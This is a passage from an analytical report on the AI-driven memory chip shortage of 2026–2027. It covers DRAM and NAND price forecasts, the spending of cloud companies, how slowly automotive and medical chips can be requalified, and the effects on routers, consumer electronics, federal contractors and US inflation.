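These groups may not lose more in 2027. TrendForce expects the supply of server DRAM and HBM to grow by 27% that year. Those products make up about half of all DRAM bits, so other buyers as a group would get less than in 2026 only if total output grew by under 14%. SEMI projected growth of 19% a year for all memory. Still, TrendForce warns that the supply of DRAM for PCs could decline, and PC makers are buying aggressively in case it does.

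### The outlook for 2027 and 2028

On November 18, 2026, TrendForce presented a forecast for conventional DRAM prices in Seoul. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives the expected increases as 5 to 10% in the first quarter of 2027, 3 to 8% in the second, and 0 to 5% in each of the last two. These ranges look modest, but they compound:

- low ends: 1.05 × 1.03 × 1.00 × 1.00 = 1.08
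- high ends: 1.10 × 1.08 × 1.05 × 1.05 = 1.31

Prices at the end of 2027 would then be 8 to 31% higher than a year earlier.

TrendForce became more cautious a week later. It said on November 25 that prices might stop rising in the second half of 2027, and on November 27 that prices for all DRAM products would fall from the first quarter of 2028, according to すまほん!!'s *メモリ価格高騰、2027年後半以降終了か？* (2026). If prices stay flat in the second half of 2027 and the earlier ranges for the first half still hold, they would rise by 8 to 19% over the year. This lowers the top of the earlier range for 2027 but not the bottom, which was already based on a flat second half.

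TrendForce also described a pessimistic scenario in which prices begin to fall in the fourth quarter of 2027. Even if price increases in the first half were at the low end of the forecast range and prices were flat in the third quarter, they would have to fall by more than 7% in the fourth to end the year lower than they began it. In the main scenario, prices at the end of 2027 would still be about six to eight times those of the third quarter of 2025.

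The revision is partly due to some Chinese cloud companies cutting the server DRAM they planned to buy for 2027 outside their long-term agreements. North American cloud companies quickly took that supply, so DRAM makers have lost little demand so far. But companies throughout the supply chain are reviewing their plans for 2027 and 2028. They worry that the result of the US midterm elections could slow data center construction, and that Nvidia may change how it helps finance neoclouds, the smaller cloud companies that specialize in AI. New US export rules could also reduce demand in Asia by restricting the supply of advanced chips to data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

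Even after lowering its forecast, TrendForce expects DRAM revenue to grow by 69% in 2027, to about $1.15 trillion. That is 27% more than the $903 billion it was forecasting just before the June letter.

NAND flash is likely to become cheaper sooner than DRAM. 권 reports that TrendForce expects contract prices to slip by 0 to 5% in the first quarter of 2027 and to fall for every type of NAND flash from the second quarter. Chinese cloud companies cut their orders for solid-state drives too, partly because they could not get enough AI processors, and this time extra North American orders did not make up for the cuts. GeekRadar's *Why SSD flash could get cheaper a year before RAM does* (2026) points out that PC makers are also fitting smaller drives. The supply of NAND bits could grow by 25 to 30% in 2027. Cheaper NAND would only partly help the coalition's members, because they also need DRAM.

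### How long hyperscalers can keep paying

DRAM prices after 2027 depend largely on the budgets of a few cloud companies. In August TrendForce estimated that memory would take 47% of major cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, while total spending rose by 50%.

Those figures imply that spending on everything except memory, such as processors, buildings and power equipment, would fall by 9% in 2027 even as total spending rose by half. For every $100 the companies spend in 2026, $47 goes to memory and $53 to everything else. In 2027 they would spend $150, with $102 going to memory and $48 to everything else. It is hard to see how the companies could install many more servers without raising the budget again or buying less memory per server.

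Morgan Stanley's estimate for 2027 is lower, at a little over half of $1.2 trillion, according to a headline in 第一财经's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026). Either share would be a heavy burden. TrendForce said in July that some cloud companies were already spending more cash than their businesses brought in.

### Why the chipmakers expect a longer shortage

The memory makers forecast a later end to the shortage. Samsung expects it to last through 2028, and Chey Tae-won of SK Hynix's parent company spoke of 2030. SK Hynix says its DRAM and HBM output is effectively sold out through 2029, although that includes deals it is still negotiating. *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim* (Morales, 2026) contrasts such claims with TrendForce's outlook.

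The two sides disagree less than it seems, because TrendForce predicts when prices will start to fall, while the makers predict how long demand will exceed what they can produce. In 2028, prices could decline from a very high level while every fab still sells all its output. The two sides also mostly agree about new factories, which TrendForce expects to add little output before 2028.

TrendForce and the memory makers disagree mainly about demand. TrendForce's main scenario assumes that growth in server shipments slows in 2028 while DRAM supply keeps growing strongly. Chey's point about construction times explains why supply is slow to respond, but it doesn't show that demand will keep growing until 2030. The makers' contracts are better evidence, and they cover more than half of SK Hynix's capacity for 2027 and 2028. Kim Yong-kwan, a Samsung president, has also played down the danger from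 struggling neoclouds, which by Samsung's count make up only about 8% of the market.

The makers benefit from these forecasts because a customer who expects scarcity until 2030 is more willing to sign a long agreement and pay a deposit, and shareholders like to hear that profits will last. TrendForce sells its research to both buyers and sellers of memory, so it has less reason to favor either, but it depends on the same companies for its information. Counterpoint, which has a similar business, expects prices to stabilize around the middle of 2027. Goldman Sachs, whose clients trade the makers' shares, recently cut its target prices for Samsung and SK Hynix because of doubts about 2028, even though it thinks DRAM supply in 2027 may be the tightest in 15 years.

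TrendForce's dates for a turn in prices are more plausible than 2030, but its record in this surge is poor. In late October 2025, a month into the quarter, *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) raised TrendForce's forecast for that quarter's price increase from 8–13% to 18–23%. The actual increase was 45–50%. In January 2026, TrendForce said DRAM revenue could reach $404 billion that year, and the industry passed that figure within three quarters. These forecasts were all too low, but forecasters surprised by rising demand may be just as slow to notice when it weakens.

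## Why carmakers and medical device makers cannot switch chips quickly

The coalition's third premise is that the shortage harms other industries, though for cars and medical devices it warned only of risks. CSIS went further than the associations did, summarizing the warning as disruption to car and medical device manufacturing.

The risk is plausible because carmakers and medical device makers must put a replacement chip through lengthy testing and approval, called qualification, before they can use it. A company can therefore run out of one memory chip while a similar one is on sale, because it can't use the similar chip until it is qualified.

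### What memory does in a car and in a medical device

A modern car contains dozens of small computers, and most of them need no separate memory chip. The controller for an engine or an airbag usually has a little memory built into its processor. But the touchscreen computer needs low-power DRAM to run programs and NAND flash to store maps and software. The driver-assistance computer holds camera images in DRAM while it detects lanes and pedestrians.

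High-end cars from makers such as Mercedes-Benz and BMW use 4 to 24 gigabytes of memory, according to the ANI news agency's *Memory Chip Rivals Target Automotive Industry Growth* (2026). The more advanced versions of cars that can steer and control their speed under the driver's supervision need about 70 gigabytes.

Carmakers can sometimes sell a car without a part that is in short supply. In late 2021, GM left heated seats out of many models because it didn't have enough chips. A touchscreen is harder to omit, because US safety rules require new cars to show a rear-view camera image and most cars show it on the touchscreen.

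Medical devices vary more in the memory they use. A CT scanner, ultrasound machine or bedside monitor contains something close to an ordinary computer that uses DRAM to build and display images. An infusion pump may need only a small flash chip for its drug settings, and a pacemaker's memory is usually part of a custom chip. A DRAM shortage therefore threatens hospital equipment much more than implants.

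Price is also a minor problem for makers of large machines. At late November's spot price for DDR4, 64 gigabytes would cost about $2,700, a small fraction of the price of a scanner that sells for several hundred thousand dollars. Being unable to get the chip at all could do the manufacturer more harm.

### Qualifying a chip for a car

A car chip may have to start at −40 °C and keep working at 105 °C for 15 years, whereas a laptop chip normally only has to work indoors. Heat is a particular problem for DRAM because it makes the charge in the memory cells leak faster, so the chip typically has to refresh them twice as often above 85 °C.

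The chipmaker tests the chip first, usually under AEC-Q100, a standard from the Automotive Electronics Council, an industry body. The tests include repeated heating and cooling, high humidity and electric shocks. In the main test of working life, the chipmaker runs 231 chips from three production lots at high temperature, and none may fail. If 1% of chips had a fault that this test detects, a sample of 231 would pass only about 10% of the time.

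This test takes weeks even though it speeds up aging. An example in the standard assumes that a car runs for 12,000 hours over 15 years, with the chip at 87 °C on average. The Arrhenius equation gives the factor by which a hotter chip ages faster:

exp[(E/k) × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂)]

Here T₁ and T₂ are the normal and test temperatures in kelvin, k is Boltzmann's constant, and E describes how strongly a type of failure depends on heat. If E is 0.7 electronvolts, the usual value, a chip at 125 °C ages about 8.6 times as fast as one at 87 °C. The chipmaker can therefore reproduce 12,000 hours of driving in about 1,400 hours, or 58 days. Much higher temperatures would shorten the test further but would also cause failures that never happen in a car.

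The chip then goes to a parts supplier such as Bosch, which builds it into a finished computer and tests that computer again. Finally the carmaker checks that the supplier's production line makes the part consistently, and tries the part in vehicles. No rule sets the total time, and companies differ, but these are rough ranges:

| Step | Who does it | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Chip reliability tests | Chipmaker | 3–6 months |
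| New circuit board and software | Parts supplier | 3–12 months |
| Heat, vibration and interference tests on the finished part | Parts supplier | 3–6 months |
| Production approval and vehicle tests | Carmaker | 2–6 months |

The steps take about one to two and a half years if done one after another, although companies can overlap some of them. Switching to a chip of the same generation that has already passed the reliability tests can take well under a year. Moving from LPDDR4 to LPDDR5 takes longer because it may require a new processor as well as a new board. Chips from a Chinese supplier would have to pass the same tests, so buying them would not avoid any of these steps.

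### Changing a chip in a medical device

A US device maker also has to show that a redesigned product works, and for some changes it needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Engineers first assess what could go wrong, since a different memory chip may start more slowly, draw more current or need new firmware (the low-level software that controls the hardware). They then test the changed device, including its electrical safety and resistance to interference from other hospital equipment. This work commonly takes six to 18 months.

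The manufacturer next decides whether the FDA must review the change. Most moderate-risk devices, such as patient monitors, reach the market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the manufacturer shows that a device is as safe and effective as one already on sale. A change needs a new 510(k) only if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Swapping a memory chip for an equivalent one often doesn't need one, and the manufacturer records its reasoning in its own files.

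If a review is necessary, the FDA aims to finish within 30 days for some changes to a company's own device. An ordinary 510(k) review takes about five months in practice, including the time the company spends answering questions. The highest-risk products, such as pacemakers, have a stricter approval process, and the FDA can take six months or more to review a significant design change.

For many devices, the company's own engineering and testing take longer than the FDA's review. A manufacturer that began an 18-month redesign when the coalition sent its letter would finish in December 2027, around the time TrendForce expects DRAM prices to have stopped rising.

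### Why carmakers don't simply outbid data centers

Qualification explains why a carmaker needs a particular chip, but not why it would fail to get it. At the spot prices of late November 2026, the 16 gigabytes of DRAM in an average car would cost about $480 as DDR5 or $680 as DDR4, roughly 1% of the $50,000 price of a typical new US car. Yet one missing chip can stop production. In October 2025, Honda halted a Mexican plant after a dispute between the Dutch and Chinese governments cut off basic chips made by Nexperia.

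Suppose each car has 16 gigabytes of memory and brings in $5,000 more than its parts and labor cost. The carmaker would be better off paying an extra $300 per gigabyte, seven to ten times the spot price, than losing the sale. No data center operator would pay that much. Carmakers also need little memory in total. If the world builds 90 million cars a year with 16 gigabytes each, they use about 1.4 exabytes, less than 4% of Commercial Times' estimate of global DRAM capacity.

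Carmakers cannot immediately get a chip that is no longer made, even if they offer a high price. They keep a design in production for years and then need spare parts for it, whereas memory makers replace their products much faster. When Micron began phasing out LPDDR4, a carmaker could place a large final order or pay to keep a line open, but only before the line closed. Micron has since partly changed course, which shows that carmakers' money has some effect. The expansion at its Virginia plant began production earlier in 2026 and is meant to support the long lives of car products, according to S&P Global (2026).

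The company that buys the chip is also usually not the one that would lose a sale without it. A parts supplier buys the memory and sells the carmaker a finished computer, often at a price they agreed years earlier. If the memory becomes $400 more expensive, the supplier may lose money on every unit. The carmaker would rather pay the extra $400 than lose a $50,000 sale, but first it has to learn of the problem and renegotiate, and the supplier may be buying through a distributor.

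Small orders make switching harder. A car-grade chip needs its own tests and years of support, yet a car-parts supplier may want only tens of thousands of one version. A memory maker can earn more from a single large server contract with much less work. Carmakers could pay a premium, but memory makers mostly negotiate with customers they know rather than auctioning chips, so a parts supplier cannot simply outbid Amazon. Medical device makers buy even less, and a small one has little chance of negotiating directly with Samsung.

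Finally, other customers have already reserved much of the supply under multi-year agreements, including most of Micron's output for 2027. A late bidder has to compete for the rest or persuade Micron to break an existing agreement.

Large carmakers can sign such agreements too. *GM signs automotive chip supply agreement with Micron* (Mishra, 2026) reported on July 2 that GM had arranged a longer-term supply of memory and storage directly with Micron. The deal covers low-power DRAM and two kinds of flash, according to S&P Global, and the companies will work together to qualify newer memory for future vehicles. GM therefore bypasses the parts suppliers and can start earlier on the next change of chip. SEMI also wrote that memory makers were using "structural allocations to critical end sectors", but it did not name the sectors or say how much memory they received.

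These obstacles are serious for a company that notices the shortage late or buys in small quantities, but much less so for GM, which can commit billions of dollars and plan several years ahead.

### What happened in 2026

The cost to carmakers is well documented, but not how much of it comes from memory. GM expected about $2 billion of commodity inflation in 2026, including logistics and DRAM, according to EconoTimes' *GM Expects $2 Billion in Commodity Inflation* (2026). By July, GM expected new-car prices to rise that year, partly because of the AI boom, according to Carscoops' *GM Now Expects New Car Prices To Rise This Year* (2026).

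In July, on Ford's *Second Quarter 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), its chief financial officer said the company expected commodities to cost just over $2 billion more in 2026 than in 2025. By October the estimate was about $2.5 billion, according to Whiston's *Ford Earnings* (2026). AlphaSense's *Ford Motor Co Earnings* (2026) reports that Ford expects commodities, memory and logistics together to add roughly another $2 billion in costs in 2027, and plans to offset this through efficiency and revenue measures.

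These totals include more than the cost of the memory shortage. Ford also faces higher prices for copper, steel and fuel, and the Iran war has raised freight costs, according to Trend's *Ford übertrifft Gewinnerwartungen im Q3* (2026). Memory could still be a substantial part of the totals. For a company that makes 4 million vehicles a year with 16 gigabytes in each, every $10 increase in the price per gigabyte adds $640 million to annual costs.

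Bosch has given the clearest figure for memory alone. Wu Yongqiao, who runs its intelligent driving business in China, said higher DDR memory prices had added about €2 billion to costs across the group, according to Yicai Global's *Rising Memory, Chip Prices Eat Into China's Auto Industry Profits* (2026). That is around 2% of the group's annual sales of roughly €90 billion. Wu gave no period for the increase, and the figure covers the whole group, which also makes appliances and power tools. Parts suppliers have a reason to publicize such costs while they negotiate with carmakers over who pays them, but €2 billion is too large to be only a bargaining position.

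Some of the cost has reached buyers. The Chinese carmaker BYD raised its prices for driver assistance by 20%, according to *AI memory shortage is now increasing the price of cars* (Morales, 2026). In an April letter, Senator Bernie Moreno had listed cars first among the products becoming more expensive (Office of Senator Moreno, 2026). But the large US carmakers have absorbed much of the increase without a fall in profit. GM's core profit rose by about 22% in the third quarter on strong pickup sales, although its shares fell when it warned of higher commodity costs and lower truck sales, according to KSL's *GM shares sink as automaker signals rising cost pressures*. Ford raised the low end of its profit forecast for the year.

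Evidence of lost production is much weaker. Ford sold fewer vehicles in the second quarter, and its main consumer division shipped 8% fewer to dealers, but Ford attributed its lower volumes to a shortage of aluminum from its supplier Novelis and to models it was discontinuing. It put the temporary cost of finding other aluminum at about $1.5 billion for the year. Neither Ford nor GM has reported a comparable interruption in its memory supply or given a separate cost for one.

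Conditions may be worse in China, where more new cars have advanced driver assistance. *AI demand-driven memory crunch leaves smart cars exposed* (Huang, 2026) describes sharper shortages and pressure on margins there, but its summary includes no count of lost vehicles. *AI memory squeeze pushes automakers to shield supply chains* (Huang, 2026) describes carmakers hedging against supply risks and absorbing higher costs, which fits the American evidence.

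There is little public evidence that the shortage has disrupted the supply of medical devices. The coalition named no device, manufacturer or hospital that had faced a shortage. SEMI listed cars, appliances, defense and aerospace among the affected sectors but left out medical devices, even though it later asked for faster approval of them. Delays could have occurred without becoming public, because a 2020 law requires device makers to warn the FDA of supply interruptions only in connection with a public health emergency. The coalition's warning is therefore reasonable, but it isn't supported by documented harm comparable to the carmakers' costs.

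The 2021 car chip shortage was much more damaging. Carmakers had canceled orders early in the pandemic, and chipmakers gave that capacity to electronics companies. When car sales recovered sooner than expected, there were too few microcontrollers (small processors with built-in memory) and power chips. A fire at a Japanese chip factory and a winter storm in Texas reduced supply further. The consulting firm AlixPartners estimated that the industry would build 7.7 million fewer vehicles that year and lose $210 billion in revenue. Ford expected to build about 1.1 million fewer vehicles and lose $2.5 billion in profit.

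Ford's commodity estimate for 2026 is also $2.5 billion, but that money buys materials for vehicles Ford can still build and sell. Many carmakers responded to the 2021 shortage by keeping more chips in stock and dealing directly with chipmakers, which probably helped them this time. The earlier shortage also affected many different chips in every car, while the current one affects fewer parts.

### The request for faster approvals

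The coalition wanted faster approval of regulated products and accommodation for changes to their hardware, firmware or software, according to NCTA's *Industry Coalition Letter re Memory Shortage* (2026). SEMI opposed interventions in prices and capacity but agreed on this point, proposing that the administration direct the FDA to streamline approval of medical devices that use newer, more readily available memory. Chipmakers would also benefit, because they can retire old products sooner if their customers stop needing them.

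The request could help some device makers, but it would do little for carmakers. The US government does not approve a car's chips, and carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. The chipmaker, the parts supplier and the carmaker run the tests that delay a new memory chip, so no agency can speed them up by hiring more reviewers. The FDA could save a device maker several months if the chip change needs an ordinary 510(k), but no time if it needs no review.

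Shortening the tests themselves would save more time, but at some risk to safety, because a chip can pass a few weeks of ordinary use and still wear out too early. In 2021 Tesla recalled about 135,000 cars because a flash memory chip in the touchscreen computer wore out after five or six years. Drivers could lose the rear-view camera image and the controls for defrosting the windshield.

Software changes have also caused many medical device recalls. The FDA's 2002 guidance on software validation describes 242 device recalls in the 1990s caused by software failures. In 192 of them, or 79%, the manufacturer had introduced the defect while changing the software after release. The figures are old, and a new memory chip may need only a small firmware change, but companies are most tempted to test small changes lightly.

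In March 2020, the FDA relaxed its rules to let ventilator makers change hardware, software and materials without prior review, provided the change did not create an undue risk. Hospitals were in immediate danger of running out of ventilators, so a device with unreviewed changes was better than none. Nobody has shown that the memory shortage has put patients in similar danger.

There are safer ways to save time. The FDA could publish examples of memory changes that need no new submission, so that cautious companies don't file one unnecessarily. It could also review devices at risk of a documented shortage first. And a supplier of memory or circuit boards can already file technical data with the FDA for several device makers to cite, so that they don't each have to assemble the same evidence. It is unclear whether the FDA has acted on either association's request.

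## Higher costs for networks, consumer electronics and federal contractors

The coalition says electronics and internet infrastructure already cost more. This claim is easier to check than its warnings about cars and medical devices, because shops, companies and statistical agencies publish prices.

### How a memory price rise reaches buyers

Suppose a device sells for $800 and has $500 worth of parts, including $50 of memory. If the price of memory doubles, the parts cost $550, or 10% more. Raising the device's price by $50 (about 6%) would cover the extra cost, and raising it by $80 (10%) would keep the maker's percentage margin the same. The maker can also accept less profit, fit less memory or stop selling the device.

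By the third quarter of 2026, large buyers were paying roughly five times the old price for conventional DRAM. At that price, the same memory would cost $250, and the parts as a whole would cost 40% more.

The effect also depends on memory's share of the parts cost. Counterpoint Research's *Memory Price Surge Triggers Shifts in Smartphone BOM Structure* estimates that parts for a typical phone with a wholesale price under $200 would cost 25% more in the first quarter of 2026 than in the previous quarter, with memory reaching 43% of the total. If other parts cost the same as before, memory's share must have started at about 29% and its cost must have risen by nearly 90%. In phones that wholesale for $400 to $600, memory's share was 25% in the first quarter, and Counterpoint expected it to reach 36% by the second.

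Counterpoint Research's *600% Memory Price Surge Threatens Telcos’ Broadband Router, Set-Top Box Supply* (2026) reports that memory prices rose almost sevenfold for routers over nine months, compared with threefold for phones. It is also a likely source of NCTA's figure for memory's share of router costs, which it applies only to low- and mid-range routers.

| Device | Memory's share of parts cost before | Memory price multiplied by | Rise in parts cost |
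|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 10% | 2 | 10% |
| Cheap phone, early 2026 | 29% | 1.9 | 25% |
| Router, year to February 2026 | 3% | 7–8 | about 20% |

The last two rows are calculated from Counterpoint's figures. A router maker could ignore memory when it was 3% of the cost, but not after memory prices had risen sevenfold.

### Routers, set-top boxes and base stations

A home router uses DRAM to run its software, track every open connection and briefly hold data when the line is busy. A set-top box needs DRAM to decode video and run streaming apps. Both devices store their software in flash memory. In a mobile network, the base station's processing unit uses DRAM to hold data for each connected phone while it schedules transmissions and corrects errors.

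Four of the nine signatories come from this sector, and the way it pays for equipment helps explain why. Internet providers often supply the router, either for a monthly fee or as part of the service. They pay for it upfront and recover the cost over several years, so they cannot pass on a price increase as quickly as a shop can. They also need one for every new customer. A provider that runs out of $60 routers cannot connect households that would each have paid hundreds of dollars a year.

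The added cost is modest for a large company. In February, a router with $60 of parts would have cost about $12 more to make. Contract prices for conventional DRAM have roughly doubled since then, so the increase might now be around $25. A cable company that buys five million routers a year would then pay an extra $125 million. That is about 0.1% of revenue for a company the size of Comcast, which takes in more than $100 billion a year.

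Small rural providers are in a weaker position because they buy fewer devices, often through distributors. Many are also counting on BEAD, the federal government's $42 billion program for extending broadband. Most companies submitted their final bids in mid-2025, before the worst of the surge, and a grant does not normally grow when routers become more expensive. But connecting a rural home with fiber often costs several thousand dollars, mostly for labor and construction, so $25 more for a router adds less than 1%. Memory also makes the provider's own network equipment more expensive, but each piece serves many homes.

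The coalition's claim of "significantly higher costs" for building networks is therefore doubtful for whole construction projects but much more plausible for the equipment alone. Delays could be a bigger problem than cost. Counterpoint warned in February that a shortage of routers might slow the rollout of fiber and wireless broadband.

The US providers have not published their own figures. NCTA's *Industry Stats* credits its numbers to PCWorld, Tom's Hardware and Bloomberg, and does not report what any cable company has paid or postponed. NCTA could probably have collected such figures from its members, which would have strengthened its case.

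The best company evidence comes from Ericsson, the Swedish maker of mobile network equipment. TelecomTV's *Chip crunch gives Ericsson a headache* (2026) reports that the company's costs rose in the first quarter of 2026, especially for semiconductors, and that Ericsson partly blamed AI demand. Its adjusted operating profit was 5.2 billion Swedish crowns ($566 million), about 4% less than analysts had expected. But Ericsson also blamed slower sales in North America, according to RTÉ's *Ericsson lags profit expectations as AI demand drives up chip costs* (2026).

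Ericsson said its resilient supply chain had limited the financial effect in the second quarter, according to a report carried by Euronext. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies thought the fourth quarter could be worse. Ericsson had been substituting and redesigning products to save money. Its chief financial officer, Lars Sandström, warned that it might also have to raise prices in new tenders and renegotiate existing contracts, according to TelecomTV's *Ericsson warns of future price rises in Ekholm’s final quarterly results*. US mobile carriers would pay any increase only as they sign or revise contracts, so much of the cost may not have reached them yet.

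The added cost has not yet shown up in household internet bills either. Prices for internet service fell 0.5% in October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Table 6. Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers (CPI-U)* (2026), and the same table indicates that they fell even faster in August and September. Competition between cable, fiber and wireless providers may be forcing them to absorb the cost. The falling prices don't contradict the coalition, which wrote about the cost of infrastructure rather than the price of service.

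### Phones, computers and game consoles

Households are paying more for electronics. In June, Apple raised the prices of laptops and iPads by about 15 to 25%, with one top MacBook going from $1,699 to $1,999. On the same day, Microsoft announced that the Xbox would cost $100 more by August. Both companies blamed memory. Rugaber (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Massive data center buildout poses latest inflation threat for consumers* that Sony, Dell and HP also raised prices. At the start of 2026, Dell had expected increases of 15 to 20%, according to CSIS.

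Phone makers followed, and by September Huawei, Oppo, Xiaomi and Apple had raised the prices of some models, according to *AI capacity crunch drives up consumer tech costs, deepening China's deflation* (Shu, 2026). Lenovo, the world's largest PC maker, has warned that high memory prices could last beyond 2030, according to *Lenovo warns elevated memory prices could become the new norm beyond 2030* (Liang, 2026).

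The price increases are about as large as one would expect from the cost of memory. In the earlier example, a fivefold rise in memory prices adds $200 to the cost of an $800 device, or 25% of its price. Tariffs have also made imported electronics more expensive, and companies have some incentive to blame a well-known shortage for increases they wanted anyway.

People who buy memory on its own have seen much steeper increases, since their purchase includes no cheaper parts to reduce the overall rise. Star-Telegram's *Goldman Sachs sees new inflation pressure from AI* (2026) reports that a popular 32-gigabyte set of DDR5 rose from about $110 to $415 on Amazon in a year. A manager at a Hong Kong shop that builds custom PCs told AFP that business had halved since prices began to rise. Customers who didn't need memory urgently were waiting or choosing a less powerful chip, according to *AI keeps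 consumer prices high in ‘RAMaggedon’ chip crunch* (2026).

The American retailer Best Buy, by contrast, reported that higher prices were not deterring its customers, who were still buying laptops and other electronics they needed, according to CSIS. Both accounts can be true, because a laptop that costs 20% more is still worth buying for someone whose old one has broken, whereas a PC enthusiast can put off an upgrade that costs four times as much. Some of Best Buy's customers may also have bought early to avoid further increases, which would mean fewer sales later. Analysts still expected PC shipments to fall in 2026, and executives at the National Retail Federation worried that people would replace their devices less often.

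Fewer sales may matter more than higher prices to the two retail associations in the coalition. A shop that sells fewer laptops at a higher price can still earn as much as before, but not if customers stop coming. Retail TouchPoints' *Retail Associations Warn of Memory Chip Shortage* (2026) notes that retailers also need memory for their checkout and inventory systems.

Cheap devices are the most likely to disappear. In a July letter to Secretary Lutnick, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, cited a forecast that rising memory costs would reduce the number of phones under $400 on the market by 22% for the rest of 2026 and 2027 (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). The letter is partisan and blames the Trump administration for the shortage, but the forecast comes from press coverage. It fits Counterpoint's estimates,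 because a company that earns a few dollars on a cheap phone cannot absorb a 25% increase in the cost of parts.

Revenue from tablets under $500 has also fallen, and buyers with little money are turning to refurbished tablets that are often two or three generations old, according to TechInsights' *High Memory Prices Put New Tablet Sales at Risk, Boosting Refurbished Market* (2026). The game company Valve delayed its Steam Machine console because of memory and storage shortages, IndustryWeek's *Another Chip Shortage Is on the Horizon* (2026) reported in April.

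Official data also show prices rising, but by less than the announced increases. US computer prices rose year on year for only the second time in 15 years, according to Counterpoint Research. Over the three months to October, they rose at an annualized rate of 25%, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Computer and Peripheral Prices Rise at a 25% Annualized Pace* (2026), or just under 6% over the three months. Most of that increase came before October, when computer prices rose only 0.5%.

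Smartphone prices rose 1.4% in October, the largest monthly increase on record, though the record is short. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives a standard error of 0.77 points, so the true increase could easily have been half as large. Apple also launched a new phone, the iPhone Duo, that month. Television prices rose 3.3%, the most since August 2021.

These indexes probably understate the harm to poorer households. When a better $250 phone replaces a $150 one, statisticians try to count only the part of the price increase that isn't due to higher quality. The index therefore barely reflects the loss to someone who had only $150 to spend and can no longer buy a new phone.

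### Federal contractors

The coalition also wrote about delays and disruption for federal contractors, especially small businesses. Under a firm fixed-price contract, the government pays the agreed amount whatever the contractor's costs. Suppose a small firm agrees to supply an agency with 500 laptops at $1,000 each and expects to buy them for $950. If its supplier then raises the price by 15%, each laptop costs $1,092.50, and the expected profit of $25,000 becomes a loss of about $46,000.

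The firm could wait for a better price, but then it would deliver late. The agency may then cancel the contract, buy the laptops elsewhere and charge the firm the difference. Federal contracts excuse delays that a contractor could not have prevented, but a firm that can still get the laptops at a higher price will usually struggle to claim this. Some contracts include a clause that lets the price rise with costs. Small resellers are particularly exposed because they hold little stock and have few other contracts to offset a loss.

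There is little public evidence that any of this has happened on a significant scale. The coalition cited no contract, agency or firm, and none of the nine associations exists mainly to represent federal contractors. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence against the claim, though, because a contractor that is losing money has good reason to keep quiet when it wants the agency's next order.

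Congress addressed a similar problem in late 2022, when it allowed the Pentagon to pay more on fixed-price contracts that inflation had made unprofitable, but it set aside no money for the increases. Agencies could more easily help today's contractors by extending deadlines or accepting substitute models.

### The effect on US inflation

Computers, phones, software and similar goods make up only 0.75% of the consumer price index (CPI), the Labor Department's measure of household prices. A household that spends $80,000 a year in the same proportions spends about $600 on these goods, so a 20% price increase would cost it $120 a year.

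The same weights put these goods at just under 1% of the core index, which excludes food and energy, so a 10% increase in their prices would add roughly 0.1 of a percentage point to core inflation. The J.P. Morgan economist Abiel Reinhart reached the same figure for hardware, according to Webull's *AI Memory Boom Is Causing ‘Chipflation’*. In October these goods contributed 0.003 points of the month's 0.4% rise in consumer prices. *Price pressures persisted in October* (Brown, 2026) lists recreation, medical care, car insurance and airline fares among the main causes of that month's core inflation.

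Estimates for AI as a whole are higher because they also include software and electricity. In July, Megan Peters of Goldman Sachs estimated that AI was adding about 0.2 points a year to core PCE inflation, the Federal Reserve's preferred measure, and would be adding 0.5 by the end of 2026, according to the Star-Telegram. In November, Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, attributed about a quarter of excess inflation to AI (Ehsan, 2026, *Fed's Bowman Says AI Now Drives About a Quarter of America's Excess Inflation*). If "excess" means core PCE inflation above the Fed's 2% target, and core PCE inflation is still near May's 3.4%, AI's contribution would be about 0.35 points. Tariffs were adding more in February, about 0.8 points, according to a Fed estimate cited by the Minneapolis Fed.

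Part of AI's measured effect on inflation may be a statistical artifact. *Measurement of “Computer Software and Accessories” Inflation* (Barbarino, Diercks and Miran, 2026) examines a category whose price index rose at an annualized rate of 73% between November 2025 and March 2026, after falling by about 5% a year for decades. The increase alone added two-thirds of a percentage point to annualized core PCE inflation.

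The PCE category contains software and related services but no memory products. But the Commerce Department, which compiles the PCE index, takes the category's price changes from the CPI category of the same name, which includes flash drives. Barbarino and colleagues found that the best-selling flash drives had become about 70% more expensive since November. Higher flash drive prices therefore make software appear more expensive in the PCE index, where the category makes up 1.2% of core PCE, compared with only 0.035% of core CPI.

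They estimate that correcting the mismatch would reduce the category's contribution to goods inflation by up to 25%. If the same proportion applies to core inflation as a whole, flash drives and other blank media wrongly added as much as 0.17 points to the annualized rate that winter. The mismatch may also help explain why Goldman expects a peak effect of only 0.1 points on average in other rich countries. Memory costs about the same everywhere, but software and accessories have less than half the weight in those countries' indexes.

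The distortion matters because the Fed bases its interest rate decisions partly on this index. John Williams, president of the New York Fed, said in July that the central bank should not ignore AI's effect on prices if demand keeps exceeding supply, according to Rugaber. Preston Caldwell, Morningstar's chief US economist, thinks continued AI demand could lead the Fed to raise rates several times in 2027, according to EconoTimes. Households would then pay more for mortgages and car loans as well as for laptops, and higher rates would not speed up the construction of memory fabs.

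## Using subsidies, tax credits and trade deals to expand memory production

The coalition and the chipmakers agree on making more memory as a remedy. Both want the government to support new factories, use its trade deals and remove regulatory obstacles. SEMI also asked for specific tax changes and wrote to the secretaries of state and defense as well as to Bessent and Lutnick.

More capacity would relieve the shortage, but slowly. A company that decided in June 2026 to build a fab would probably not sell much memory from it before 2031.

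### How little memory the United States makes

Micron is the only company that makes memory wafers in the United States, as 杨 noted in *要求内存增产！美国行业团体致函特朗普政府，敦促应对AI引发的存储芯片供应危机*. Most of its current US output comes from its Virginia fab, which specializes in older kinds of DRAM for cars and industrial equipment. In December 2024 the Commerce Department said the country made less than 2% of the world's advanced memory, and hoped to raise that share to about 10% by 2035.

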